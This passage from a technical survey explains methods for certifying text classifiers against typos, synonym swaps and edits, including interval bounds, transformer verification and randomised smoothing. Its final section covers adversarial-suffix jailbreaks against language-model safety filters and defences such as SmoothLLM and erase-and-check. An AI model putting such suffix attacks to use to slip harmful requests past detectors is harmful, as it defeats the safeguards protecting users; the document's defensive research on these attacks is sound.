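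Measurements of the boxes support this explanation. After certified training of the convolutional network, the extra layer narrowed the box, relative to how much the vectors vary across the vocabulary, for 78.2 per cent of the words with substitutes, compared with 54.5 per cent after normal training.

### How robust the trained networks are

The next table gives Jia and colleagues' test results as percentages, with accuracy under attack before the slash and certified accuracy after it.

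| Texts and network | Normal training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, average of word vectors | 9.6 / 0.8 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9 / 0.1 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, recurrent | 6.9 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, sum of word vectors | 40.5 / 2.3 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

For every network with certified training, the two figures differ by at most 2.3 points, so even a perfect attack or proof method could change them only slightly.

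On film reviews, accuracy under attack was more than twice as high with certified training as with data augmentation. On the short SNLI sentences, certified training beat augmentation by only 6.5 points for the model that sums word vectors and 2.9 points for the attention model. The augmented networks may be nearly as robust on SNLI, although IBP could prove their robustness for few of the texts.

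On long reviews, certified training appears to correct the weakness left by augmentation. The interval bound adds up all the small harmful effects that randomly altered reviews rarely combine, so training has to shrink their total. The remaining errors fit this account. The genetic attack either broke the certified convolutional network by changing a couple of words or failed altogether. Where the attack succeeded, the network had given the correct label more than 70 per cent probability in only 14 per cent of cases, compared with 87 per cent for the augmented network.

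The recurrent network did worst, perhaps because it processes hundreds of words one after another and any looseness in the bounds can grow at each step. Jia and colleagues checked whether such a network could learn to remember anything under certified training. They gave it sequences of 3 to 10 words, far shorter than a film review, and asked whether the first and last words were the same, while an attacker could replace all the words between them with any others. The network reached 100 per cent certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but only after 50 passes of normal training before the bounds were introduced.

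Certified training also encourages networks to rely on words that the attacker can't change, since the boxes for those words have no width. To limit this on IMDB, Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary that supplied the substitutes. But 24,389 words in that vocabulary also have no substitutes, so the networks could still rely on them.

The exhaustive accuracies that Huang and colleagues measured do not depend on IBP. The table compares the results, in per cent, of the two training methods that did best.

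| Texts and budget | Adversarial training | Certified training |
|---|---|---|
| SST, three typos | 25.8 | 73.1 |
| SST, three synonyms | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AG News, two typos | 81.6 | 87.1 |

The gains therefore reflect real robustness, not just networks that are easier to analyse. With adversarial training on SST, 53 per cent of sentences were labelled correctly as written but had labels that a permitted typo could change, compared with about 1 per cent with certified training. For synonyms the advantage is only 1.9 points, which suggests that certified training matters most where the permitted changes do most damage. HotFlip's attack accuracy was also far closer to exhaustive accuracy on the certified networks, matching it to within a tenth of a point in both typo experiments and exceeding it by 0.7 points for synonyms.

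### Interval training in 2025 and 2026

Seven years on, intervals are still the basis of the leading methods for certified training of image classifiers. *Position* (2025) describes IBP as more general than the main alternative, convex relaxation, which usually gives tighter bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe two newer methods that mix intervals with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises

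α B(x) + (1 − α) ℓ(x̂),

a weighted average of an overestimate and an underestimate of the worst-case loss. SABR finds a damaging input with an attack and computes intervals for a small box around it instead of the whole permitted region.

Neither training loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst case. The certificates are still valid because researchers run a separate, complete verifier on the finished network. A developer can train with any loss that works, as long as the final proof is sound. Kaulen and colleagues tuned old and new methods with the same search procedure and found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had claimed, especially for larger changes to the image.

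Recent work on text still compares new methods with that of Jia and colleagues. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, an IBP-trained convolutional network keeps about 76 per cent accuracy on IMDB under three attacks, close to the 75.0 per cent from 2019. The paper calls IBP overly conservative and proposes penalising a bound on how fast each output of the network can change with each input. *S-GBT* adds a penalty on how fast those rates can change.

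The two papers report "certified robust accuracy" of up to 84.3 per cent on IMDB and 90.7 per cent on Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions sorted by topic. Both figures are in fact accuracies under a particle swarm attack, so they are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The Yahoo! figure, which is for the newest method, counts only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. Because the classifier's clean accuracy was 63.3 per cent, that figure is equivalent to about 57 per cent of all texts. The same table lists 54.8 per cent for IBP and 67.3 per cent for the newest method's predecessor, from 2025. If those two figures count all texts, as they appear to, the newest method is slightly ahead of IBP under that attack and well behind its predecessor.

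## Proofs for transformers and for inserted or deleted characters

Interval bounds become too loose to prove much about deep networks with attention. They also require every version of a text to have the same length, which rules out inserted and deleted characters. Researchers have since tightened the bounds enough to cover small transformers, but for insertions and deletions they have mostly had to look for other kinds of proof.

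### Bounds that depend on the input

Linear relaxation gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit that are linear functions of the input instead of constants. This keeps track of which inputs a number depends on. In the two-word classifier with the constant −1.5, interval bounds failed although all six texts were safe. With x₁ in [0.8, 1.2] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.5], the inputs to both ReLU units are always positive, so h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂ and h₂ is exactly x₁ − x₂. The margin is therefore

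(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1.5 = 2x₁ − 1.5.

The x₂ terms cancel, and the lowest possible margin is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.8. The proof succeeds.

If a ReLU unit's input z can be negative or positive, somewhere between ℓ and u, no single line matches the unit's output. The method then uses one line above it and one below:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, where changes A and B broke the classifier only when made together, the unit's input was a + b − 1, which lies in [−1, 1]. Its output is therefore at most (a + b)/2, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.7a − 0.8b. This bound is lowest at a = b = 1, where it equals −0.5, the exact margin when both changes are made. Interval bounds gave −0.8. In a larger network, the lines usually fit less well, and their errors build up from layer to layer.

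### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer's attention layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each word's current vector. To score word j for word i, it multiplies each number in i's query by the corresponding number in j's key and adds the products. Softmax turns word i's scores into weights, and the output for word i is the weighted average of all the value vectors.

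An ordinary layer has fixed weights, so only its inputs are uncertain. In attention, an altered word can change both factors of a product, first when queries multiply keys and again when attention weights multiply values.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, bounded each product by two planes. Suppose x lies in [ℓ_x, u_x] and y in [ℓ_y, u_y]. Neither x − ℓ_x nor y − ℓ_y can be negative, so their product can't be either. Multiplying it out gives the lower plane

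xy ≥ ℓ_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x ℓ_y.

The same argument with (x − ℓ_x)(u_y − y) gives the upper plane

xy ≤ u_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x u_y.

The same techniques then bound softmax. Linear functions bound each exponential, and adding those bounds gives bounds on the sum. Dividing by the sum is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, which also has linear bounds.

Attention also connects every position in the text to every other, which multiplies the number of coefficients a verifier must store. Shi and colleagues reduced the work by expressing the attention bounds directly in terms of the altered words. On scaled-down models for SST, this cut the time from about 178 to 27 seconds and left the average result unchanged to three decimal places.

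*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) proves that the main difficulty in certifying attention comes from the product of query and key rather than from softmax. Finding the exact worst case of a single attention head is NP-hard even with two words if both query and key may vary within boxes, but fast algorithms exist if the query is fixed.

Fast algorithms also exist when each word has a list of substitutes. Fix the substitute for the word that supplies the query. Measured along one direction, the head's output is then

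Σ wⱼvⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where vⱼ is the value of word j and wⱼ the exponential of its score. This average exceeds a threshold t exactly when Σ wⱼ(vⱼ − t) is positive. Each term of that sum depends on one word only, so one can pick the best substitute for each word separately, as with a bag-of-words classifier, and then repeat the calculation for the other choices of query word. But this solves the problem for one head. A whole transformer feeds many heads into further layers, where the effects of the substitutions interact again.

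### How the bounds weaken with depth

Shi and colleagues tested transformers with one to three layers. They let the vector of one word move up to a distance ε from its original position and looked for the largest ε at which they could prove that the label stays the same. The last step of the proof is easy because the bound on the margin is linear. For ordinary straight-line distance, the bound can fall by at most ε times the length of its vector of coefficients.

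They also tried every word in the vocabulary at the same position and recorded the distance to the nearest word that changed the label. No valid proof can certify a larger distance. The table gives the average distances.

| Texts and number of layers | Proven with intervals | Proven with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
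| SST, 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |
| Yelp, 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer shrinks the distance that interval bounds can certify by a factor of about 300 to 1,400. Linear bounds shrink far less, but on Yelp they still fall from about half the distance to the nearest damaging word with one layer to 7 per cent with three. Some of the gap between the certified distance and the nearest damaging word may be real fragility, since a point that corresponds to no word could change the label at a shorter distance. The averages come from only ten sentences per model, and these transformers had no certified training, which interval bounds depend on heavily.

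When only one word changes, testing every word in the vocabulary already shows what happens to real texts, so the proof adds little. The proof is more useful when two words change, because there are too many word pairs to test. With two words allowed to move, the average proven distance on SST was 0.229 with one layer and 0.083 with three, about half the distance for one word.

Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pretrained models because the methods of the time could not bound them tightly. The following year, *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes, another way to track dependencies. A zonotope expresses each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. In the two-word classifier, x₁ is 1.0 + 0.2e₁ and x₂ is 0.4 + 0.1e₂. The unknown e₂ cancels when the network adds h₁ and h₂,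 and the margin is 0.5 + 0.4e₁, which again lies between 0.1 and 0.9. According to *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the zonotope method was notably more efficient than the tightest form of linear relaxation but did not verify more.

### Choosing between two planes

The lower plane that Shi and colleagues used for a product is not the only one available. Starting from (u_x − x)(u_y − y) instead gives

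xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

The original plane is exact where x or y is at its lower limit, and this second plane is exact where either is at its upper limit. The larger of the two is a better bound than either alone, but it isn't a plane, and tracking both planes for every product would take time that grows exponentially with the number of products.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to reuse the theory of ReLU networks. Call the two planes A and B. Their maximum is

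max(A, B) = A + max(0, B − A),

and the second term is a ReLU. It is therefore at least α(B − A) for any α between 0 and 1, which gives the lower bound

(1 − α)A + αB.

This is also a plane. It equals the plane of Shi and colleagues at α = 0, the alternative at α = 1, and a mixture of the two for values in between. The upper planes combine in the same way.

A mixture of the two original planes can prove robustness when neither plane can alone. Suppose x and y lie in [0, 2] and the margin is xy − x − y + 2.5. The lowest margin is 0.5, so the classifier is robust. The first plane replaces xy by 0 and the second replaces it by 2x + 2y − 4, and each gives a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin. The halfway mixture replaces xy by x + y − 2. The x and y terms then cancel, leaving a lower bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum.

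Liu and colleagues' method, BuFFeT, has two versions. The faster one, r-BuFFeT, picks one of the two planes for each product by a fixed rule that compares how far B − A can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. The other, o-BuFFeT, treats every α as adjustable and uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, to raise the lower bound on the margin until it is positive. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so if the optimisation goes poorly, o-BuFFeT can miss a proof but can't produce a false one.

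Huang, Wei and colleagues had independently published the same idea of mixing the two planes a few months earlier. They explain why no mixture can be identified as best in advance. Averaged over the whole range of x and y, all the mixtures are equally far from the true product, but whether a proof succeeds depends on the error at the worst input, which varies with the rest of the network. They report that adjusting the bounds to each task verified 85 per cent of the instances on which existing methods had failed.

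### What BuFFeT proved

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, five trained on SST and five on Yelp reviews. In each group, four models were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and the fifth was TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT with four layers. Each model had 140 verification tasks. In each task, only one word's vector could change, and ε limited the sum of the absolute changes to the vector's numbers. The researchers compared the largest ε that each method could prove.

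With one layer, all the methods performed about equally on SST, and BuFFeT was slightly ahead on Yelp. BuFFeT's advantage grew with depth. With six layers, r-BuFFeT proved distances up to 1.8 times as large as the method of Shi and colleagues did, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT, which uses a fixed rule, did worse than the older method on some tasks, mostly in the deeper models, while o-BuFFeT did worse on only one of the 1,400.

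The optimisation is slow because each step takes about as long as a full run of the older method. The table gives the average time per task on SST, in seconds, with two professional graphics processors.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

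Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took 34 to 97 times as long as the older method. Since r-BuFFeT takes at most 1.7 times as long, a user could try it first and run o-BuFFeT only on the texts that remain undecided.

The six-layer transformer, which uses vectors of 512 numbers, appears to be the largest whole text model with published proofs of this kind. Based on their dimensions, it has about 9 million weights and TinyBERT has about 4.6 million, excluding word vectors. The smaller of the two original BERT models has about 85 million by the same count. Using TinyBERT makes the tests more realistic, but it is still far smaller than the language models of 2026.

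The permitted change was also small. A certificate from these tests covers replacing one word with any other whose vector lies within the proven distance, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that few meaningful words may lie within that distance. The certificate does not cover changing several words at once.

### Why tighter planes may not be enough

BuFFeT still bounds each product separately. Ataei shows that every method that treats operations one at a time inherently loses precision. Suppose two numbers u and v may change, but u² + v² can't exceed 1. Bounding each square separately lets both reach 1, which gives a total of 2, twice the true maximum. The excess grows with more numbers.

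Transformers do this type of calculation in layer normalisation, which rescales each vector using its variance, an average of squares. For the 768-number vectors in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, separate bounds overestimate the part of the variance that depends on squared changes by a factor of 767. This helps to explain why Shi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues removed the variance from layer normalisation in the transformers they used in the earlier experiments. Shi and colleagues say that removing it made the bounds tighter with little loss of accuracy.

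Ataei's own method bounds all the products of an attention head together. On all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter bounds than linear relaxation, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When every vector entering a head could move by 0.1 per cent of its length, the bound typically exceeded the true worst case by about 1 per cent of the range over which the output could move. When the vectors could move by 1 per cent of their length, the excess was about 13 per cent. These bounds apply to single heads and do not certify the whole model.

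### When an edit changes the length

Typing errors include missing and extra letters as well as wrong ones. Deleting the first letter of a text moves every later letter one place to the left, so almost every position differs between the two versions. Interval bounds cannot represent this shift because they start with one box for each position.

Transformers usually add a position code to each word's vector, which complicates verification because a word that moves to a new place gets a new vector. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) handles this by keeping the word's own vector and the position code separate. If tⱼ is the vector of the j-th original word and pᵢ is the code for position i, the word has the vector tⱼ + pᵢ when edits move it to position i. For example, after an edit deletes "to" from "to the", the vector for "the"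 is t₂ + p₁. The verifier groups the possible internal states by the pair (i, j) instead of following every edited text separately.

Their method, ARC-Tran, builds on an earlier verifier for recurrent networks, in which each state depends only on the previous state and the current word. Attention doesn't work like that, since each output depends on all the words so far. But a weighted average can be updated one word at a time. Let f be the average so far and g the logarithm of the total weight so far. A new word with value v and score s changes the average to

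vσ(s − g) + fσ(g − s),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the logarithm of the total weight becomes ln(e^g + e^s). Written this way, the attention layer is a recurrent network, and the earlier verifier applies. Users can specify combinations of substitutions, insertions, deletions and swaps, each with its own budget. The equivalence holds for a transformer with one layer.

### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

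*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method that certifies a text without enclosing its altered versions. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. LipsLev computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that one edit can never change the margin by more than G. If a text has a margin m, k edits can lower it to m − kG at worst, so the certified number of edits is m/G, rounded down. A text with a margin of 3.2 and G = 1.5 is safe against any two edits.

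The networks are like those of the DeepMind group, with one convolutional layer that reads a few neighbouring characters at a time. G is the product of three numbers:

- The first limits how much an edit changes the list of character vectors. It is the greatest length of any character's vector, which covers insertions and deletions, or the greatest distance between two of them, which covers replacements, whichever is larger.
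- The second limits how much the filters can amplify that change. Each character appears in several overlapping windows, so this number adds up the strength of the filter weights at every place in the window.
- The third is the distance between the weights of the two labels in the last layer.

The method can handle changes in length because the network adds up the filters' outputs over the whole text. Letters that shift produce the same outputs in new places, so shifting them doesn't change the sum. To make this precise between layers, Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a distance that can compare lists of different lengths by leaving some vectors unmatched.

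The method certified nothing on normally trained networks. For SST, G was between 129 and 2,850, so a text would have needed a margin of at least roughly 129 to be certified safe against one edit. The researchers therefore divided each layer's output by its own constant during training, which keeps G at 1 or below. Adding a penalty on G to the loss worked less well, because the networks either still had almost no certified texts or gave nearly every text the same label.

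The table shows the results as percentages, for the version of each classifier with the highest certified accuracy at one edit.

| Texts | Clean | Exhaustive, one edit | Certified, one edit | Attack, two edits | Certified, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 38.80 | 46.47 | 13.93 |
| SST | 69.69 | 45.22 | 18.69 | 26.11 | 1.83 |
| IMDB | 74.57 | 67.43 | 31.37 | 59.77 | 5.90 |
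| Fake-News | 98.00 | 92.00 | 91.33 | 79.33 | 75.33 |

On AG News, about 23 per cent of the texts are safe against any single edit, but LipsLev can't prove it. The method multiplies the worst cases of all the layers, which can overestimate the harm because no real edit might reach them all at once. The overestimate grows at two edits, since the calculation assumes that the second edit does as much harm as the worst possible first one. On Fake-News, a collection of long articles, the certified figures are close to the best possible, but they were measured on only 50 articles.

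Certified texts tended to be longer than uncertified ones. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this is because one character changes the meaning of a long text less. The network's design may also contribute, because summing over more characters can produce a larger margin while G stays the same.

At one edit, exhaustive testing is a strong competitor. An AG News story has up to 85,686 versions when any one character may be replaced, inserted or deleted, compared with 722 under the DeepMind group's keyboard typos. Running the network on all of them took about half a minute per text and gives the exact answer. Interval bounds, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted to allow insertions and deletions, took slightly longer and certified fewer texts. Interval bounds beat LipsLev on IMDB and SST at one edit, but they can't handle more edits because the DeepMind group's method of stretching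 the region to cover larger budgets fails once edits change the length. At two edits the longest news story has billions of versions, but LipsLev can still certify a text with a single run of the network. Randomised smoothing also covers insertions and deletions, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

Extending LipsLev to transformers would be difficult. Most transformers take tokens of several characters as input, so editing one letter can replace or split a whole token. Standard attention also has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no single G holds for all inputs.

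### Robustness by construction

Another way to get a guarantee is to remove the differences between versions of a text before the classifier reads them. If every permitted version turns into the same code, the label can't change. The simplest form of this idea, giving each word the same code as all its neighbours, doesn't work for synonyms, because Jia and colleagues found chains of neighbours between words like "good" and "bad", which would then share a code.

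In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues made the idea work for typos. Typos create chains as well. Deleting the second letter turns "letter", "litter" and "latter" all into "ltter", so full protection would require one code for all three words and for every other word that shares a typo with any of them. The researchers therefore grouped the vocabulary into clusters that balanced two aims. A word's typos should lead to few codes, but words that a classifier needs to tell apart should keep different ones. They accepted that the typos of some words could lead to more than one code.

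A developer can then cover every allowed misspelling of a sentence by testing each of its coded versions. If one word can reach three codes and every other word only one, the classifier has to label three coded sentences correctly, even if the sentence has hundreds of millions of misspelt versions. The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies to BERT, which the bounds of Shi and colleagues could not handle. With one typo allowed in every word, BERT reached an average robust accuracy of 71.3 per cent over six tasks from GLUE. With data augmentation instead, it reached 12.2 per cent under a limited attack. The guarantee covers only the typos the researchers planned for, so a second typo in the same word can lead to an untested code.

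## Guarantees from random sampling

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy and returns the label with the most votes. The method does not analyse the network, so the base classifier can have any size or design. It works for models too large for interval or linear bounds, and even for language models that outsiders can only query over the internet.

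Randomised smoothing draws randomly altered copies of a text at prediction time, and a theorem limits how far an attacker can shift the classifier's vote over those copies. Data augmentation draws its copies during training, which doesn't guarantee how the finished classifier labels a version absent from the training data.

### How far the vote can move

The simplest form of the method keeps the words at s randomly chosen positions in a text of n words and replaces the rest with a mask symbol. A label's vote share p(x) is the fraction of the C(n, s) possible masked copies to which the base classifier gives that label.

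Suppose an attacker changes d words, and apply the same choice of positions to the original text and the altered one. If the choice includes none of the changed words, the two masked copies are identical, so the base classifier must give them the same label. The votes can differ only on the other copies, which make up a share

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

The vote share of the correct label can therefore fall by at most Δ.

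If the method keeps four words of a 20-word text, there are 4,845 possible choices. Of these, 3,876 leave out any one given word, so Δ, the fraction of choices that include a changed word, is 0.200 for one change, 0.368 for two and 0.509 for three. With only two labels, the correct one wins if its share stays above one half. A share of 0.95 stays at or above 0.582 after two changes, so the text is certified for two. After three changes the share could fall to 0.441, so the text is not certified for three.

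With more than two labels, another label can gain up to Δ while the correct label loses up to Δ, so the correct label's lead must be greater than 2Δ.

The proof doesn't depend on which words the attacker changes or what replaces them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 475 billion ways to change two words out of 20, and a certificate for two-word changes covers them all. That guarantee may be too broad for a short review, where changing "good" to "bad" should change the label. A classifier that labels both versions correctly can't have a large certified radius on such a review.

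Hiding more words makes larger radii possible. If the method keeps four words out of 20, even a unanimous vote can't certify three changes. If it keeps two, Δ for three changes is 0.284, and a share of 0.80 is enough. But the base classifier must classify the text from two words, which will usually lower the share. If the method keeps ten words of a 200-word text, a share of 0.97 certifies 12 changes.

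Readers can also use the formula to check published results. If each copy keeps s of the n words, one changed word appears in a share s/n of the copies. A method that keeps at least half of the words therefore can't certify robustness to even one changed word, even when the vote is unanimous.

### From a sample to a guarantee

A 200-word text has about 2 × 10¹⁶ masked copies with ten words visible, so nobody can count all the votes. Developers instead draw a sample and use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, to find a lower limit for the true share. At 95 per cent confidence, 19 votes out of 20 give a lower limit of 0.78, 95 out of 100 give 0.90, and 950 out of 1,000 give 0.94. In the 20-word example, the first result certifies the label against one changed word, and the other two certify it against two. Developers use one batch of copies to choose the label and a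 fresh batch to find the lower limit for its share.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. At 95 per cent confidence, up to 100 of every 2,000 certificates could be wrong on average. The uncertainty comes only from randomly drawing copies of the original text. An attacker can't exploit it by trying more versions, because the limit on how far the vote can move holds for all of them at once. When the vote is clear, greater confidence also needs few extra copies. A unanimous vote of 1,000 copies supports a lower limit of 0.997 at 95 per cent confidence and 0.993 at 99.9 per cent.

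The deployed system also has to estimate its vote from a sample, which is a more practical weakness. Two changes could reduce the correct label's true share of the vote in the example to about 0.57. A vote of 100 copies would then fail to give that label a majority about one time in ten, and an attacker could resubmit the same text until that happened. With 1,000 copies, the failure rate would be below one in 100,000.

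### A certificate for the vote, not the original model

The certificate applies only to the voting classifier. A single typo might still fool the base classifier on the full text, so the certificate doesn't establish whether an existing model is robust on its own. Getting the guarantee also requires running the vote on every incoming text, which takes hundreds or thousands of model calls instead of one.

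Defenders of smoothing can reply that certified training also replaces the original network, and that an attacker faces whichever system the developer deploys. This reply is sound as long as the deployed system predicts by voting. If a company certified its model by voting but served ordinary single predictions, those predictions would have no guarantee.

### Changes other than masking

The type of random alteration determines which attacks a certificate covers. SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random synonyms, so its certificates cover synonym substitutions. Suppose a word and its synonym each have five possible replacements, four of which they share. The random draws for the original and altered texts can then be paired so that they agree four times in five, and changing that word changes the vote share by at most 0.2. For three such words, the limit is 1 − 0.8³, or about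 0.49.

Zeng and colleagues introduced RanMASK, the masking method described above, in 2021. It adapts an earlier defence for images that removes random pixels, and its guarantee covers replacing words with any others. RS-Del deletes random parts of a text instead of masking them. Deletion leaves no gap, so once an inserted word is deleted, the copy can match one made from the original text. The pairing argument can then cover insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

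Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, covered four operations, with a different kind of noise for each. For synonyms, they favoured close synonyms over distant ones, because they considered SAFER's equal chances unrealistic. They shuffled positions at random to cover reordering, and set random word vectors to zero to cover deletion. For insertion they added Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, to the word vectors. For that kind of noise the classic result from image recognition gives a certified distance of

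R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the top two labels, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A vote of 95 to 5 per cent certifies a distance of about 1.64σ. In tests with a recurrent network and BERT on three collections of news and reviews, Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 81.7 per cent.

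*RobustMask* (2025) extends masking beyond classification to models that rank documents in search results, where an attacker might alter a document to move it up the list.

### Language models as classifiers

*CluCERT* certifies ChatGPT-3.5, which the researchers could only query. The method uses a language model to pick the most important words and drops the rest. It then masks some of the remaining words and fills the gaps with synonyms. Finally, it groups the resulting copies by meaning and counts votes only from the largest group. The table gives the average certified radius, in words, for this method and two others. SelfDenoise uses a language model to fill in the masked words, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

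| Texts | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | *CluCERT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.16 |

The procedure needed 1,000 copies of each text. It was about 6.8 times faster than SelfDenoise because it looked up synonyms instead of using a language model to generate replacements.

The radii are small, and they depend on an estimate as well as the masking proof. *CluCERT* does not use the largest possible effect of the changed words. It assumes instead that copies containing those words vote like any others. For example, a 20-word review might have four words visible in each copy and a vote share of 0.65. Under the strict bound, changing one word can lower the share by 0.20 to 0.45, so the review gets no certificate. Under the estimate, the share falls by only 0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13 to 0.52, and the review is certified. But an attacker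 will pick the most influential word. If every copy that shows "thoughtful" votes for the correct label, replacing that word can lower the share by the full 0.20 and flip the result.

The synonyms also create a problem for the proof, which requires two copies to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. A synonym for a hidden word depends on that word, so the copies can differ if the attacker has changed it. The proof also doesn't cover the selection of the largest group, and altering the text may change which group is selected. The published radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees. They also count changes to the shortened text, so they don't cover an edit that changes which words the first step drops.

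Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested certificates by attacking them on three mixture-of-experts language models with 14 to 42 billion parameters. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. RanMASK certified 89 to 94 per cent of 100 SST sentences, depending on the model. Attacks that stayed within the certified radius broke 33 to 39 per cent of those certificates, although the stated confidence was 90 per cent. Changing "honest" to "franco" in a sentence about Hollywood films broke one of them.

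Wang and colleagues blame the router, because a changed word can send tokens to different experts, and in their view the certificate then no longer describes the same model. Their method first certifies that the experts chosen for any permitted version of a sentence stay within a pool, for example the top 20 per cent of experts in each layer. It then certifies the vote of the model restricted to those pools. The final radius is the smallest one from any layer or from the vote. With this method added to RanMASK, attacks broke 0 to 9 per cent of the SST certificates, but the share of sentences with a certificate fell to between 38 and 64 per cent, and the running time roughly doubled. They report no average radii because they consider that measure unsuitable for models with changing routes.

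Their explanation is hard to reconcile with the masking proof, which doesn't depend on the model's internals. Two identical masked copies take the same route and get the same label, however the router handles other texts. A simpler explanation is that the experiments kept 80 per cent of the words, and at that rate the strict bound can't certify even a single change. The certificates must therefore depend on the constants that Wang and colleagues estimated from samples, as in *CluCERT*.

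Their own test of the pool size supports the same conclusion. In theory, a larger pool makes certificates easier to obtain without making them less valid, but attacks on one model broke 41 to 48 per cent of the certificates when the pool held at least 40 per cent of the experts, compared with 33 per cent for RanMASK alone. The smaller pool produced more reliable certificates, but perhaps only because it filtered out doubtful cases. Wang and colleagues also intend the method to be used only on request. The model's ordinary predictions don't use the vote, so the certificate doesn't apply to them.

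### Detecting harmful requests

In language-model safety, researchers mostly certify a detector that labels requests as harmful or harmless, because this is also a classification task. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) set both an upper and a lower bound on robustness. For the upper bound, they attacked three open models using 50 harmful requests and full knowledge of each defence. Four defences without randomness kept the models safe on 0 to 2 per cent of the requests. Three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, which alters characters at random, appeared to keep them safe on 62 to 88 per cent.

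Chen and colleagues doubt the second result. Their attack could add 20 tokens, enough to make a harmful request look harmless, so they expect true robustness to be low. Random alterations interfere with the attacker's search, so a lower bound on robustness is especially important for randomised defences.

To compute a guarantee, these methods find the base classifier that would do worst on the altered text while still producing the observed vote on the original. Each random copy has one probability of arising from the original and another of arising from the altered text. The worst classifier votes correctly on copies that are likely under the original and unlikely under the altered text. Choosing those copies is a knapsack problem, which means filling a limited space with the items that have the most value for their size.

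In the 20-word masking example, 36.8 per cent of the original's copies show at least one of the two changed words and so can't arise from the altered text. The worst-case classifier is correct on all of these copies, so its share of correct votes falls from 0.95 on the original to 0.582 on the altered text. This equals the bound derived earlier, so no tighter bound is possible from the vote share alone. The same calculation gives new bounds for noise that replaces tokens with random ones.

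With that kind of noise, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens on a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters reached 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a reserved section after the request. Two tokens cover a misspelling or a swapped word, but the attacks in the same study used 20 tokens. At that length the two bounds remain far apart, and the certificates give little reason to trust the high figures for randomised defences.

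A detector can certify a larger radius by lowering the share of copies that must look harmful before it flags a request. In the masking example, lowering this threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the certified radius from two words to six. But the system would then block any harmless request if more than a tenth of its copies looked harmful.

Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives a guarantee without random sampling. To guard against added endings of up to 20 tokens, the system deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and the 20 shortened versions, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the system rejects the prompt whenever the filter would flag that request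 alone.

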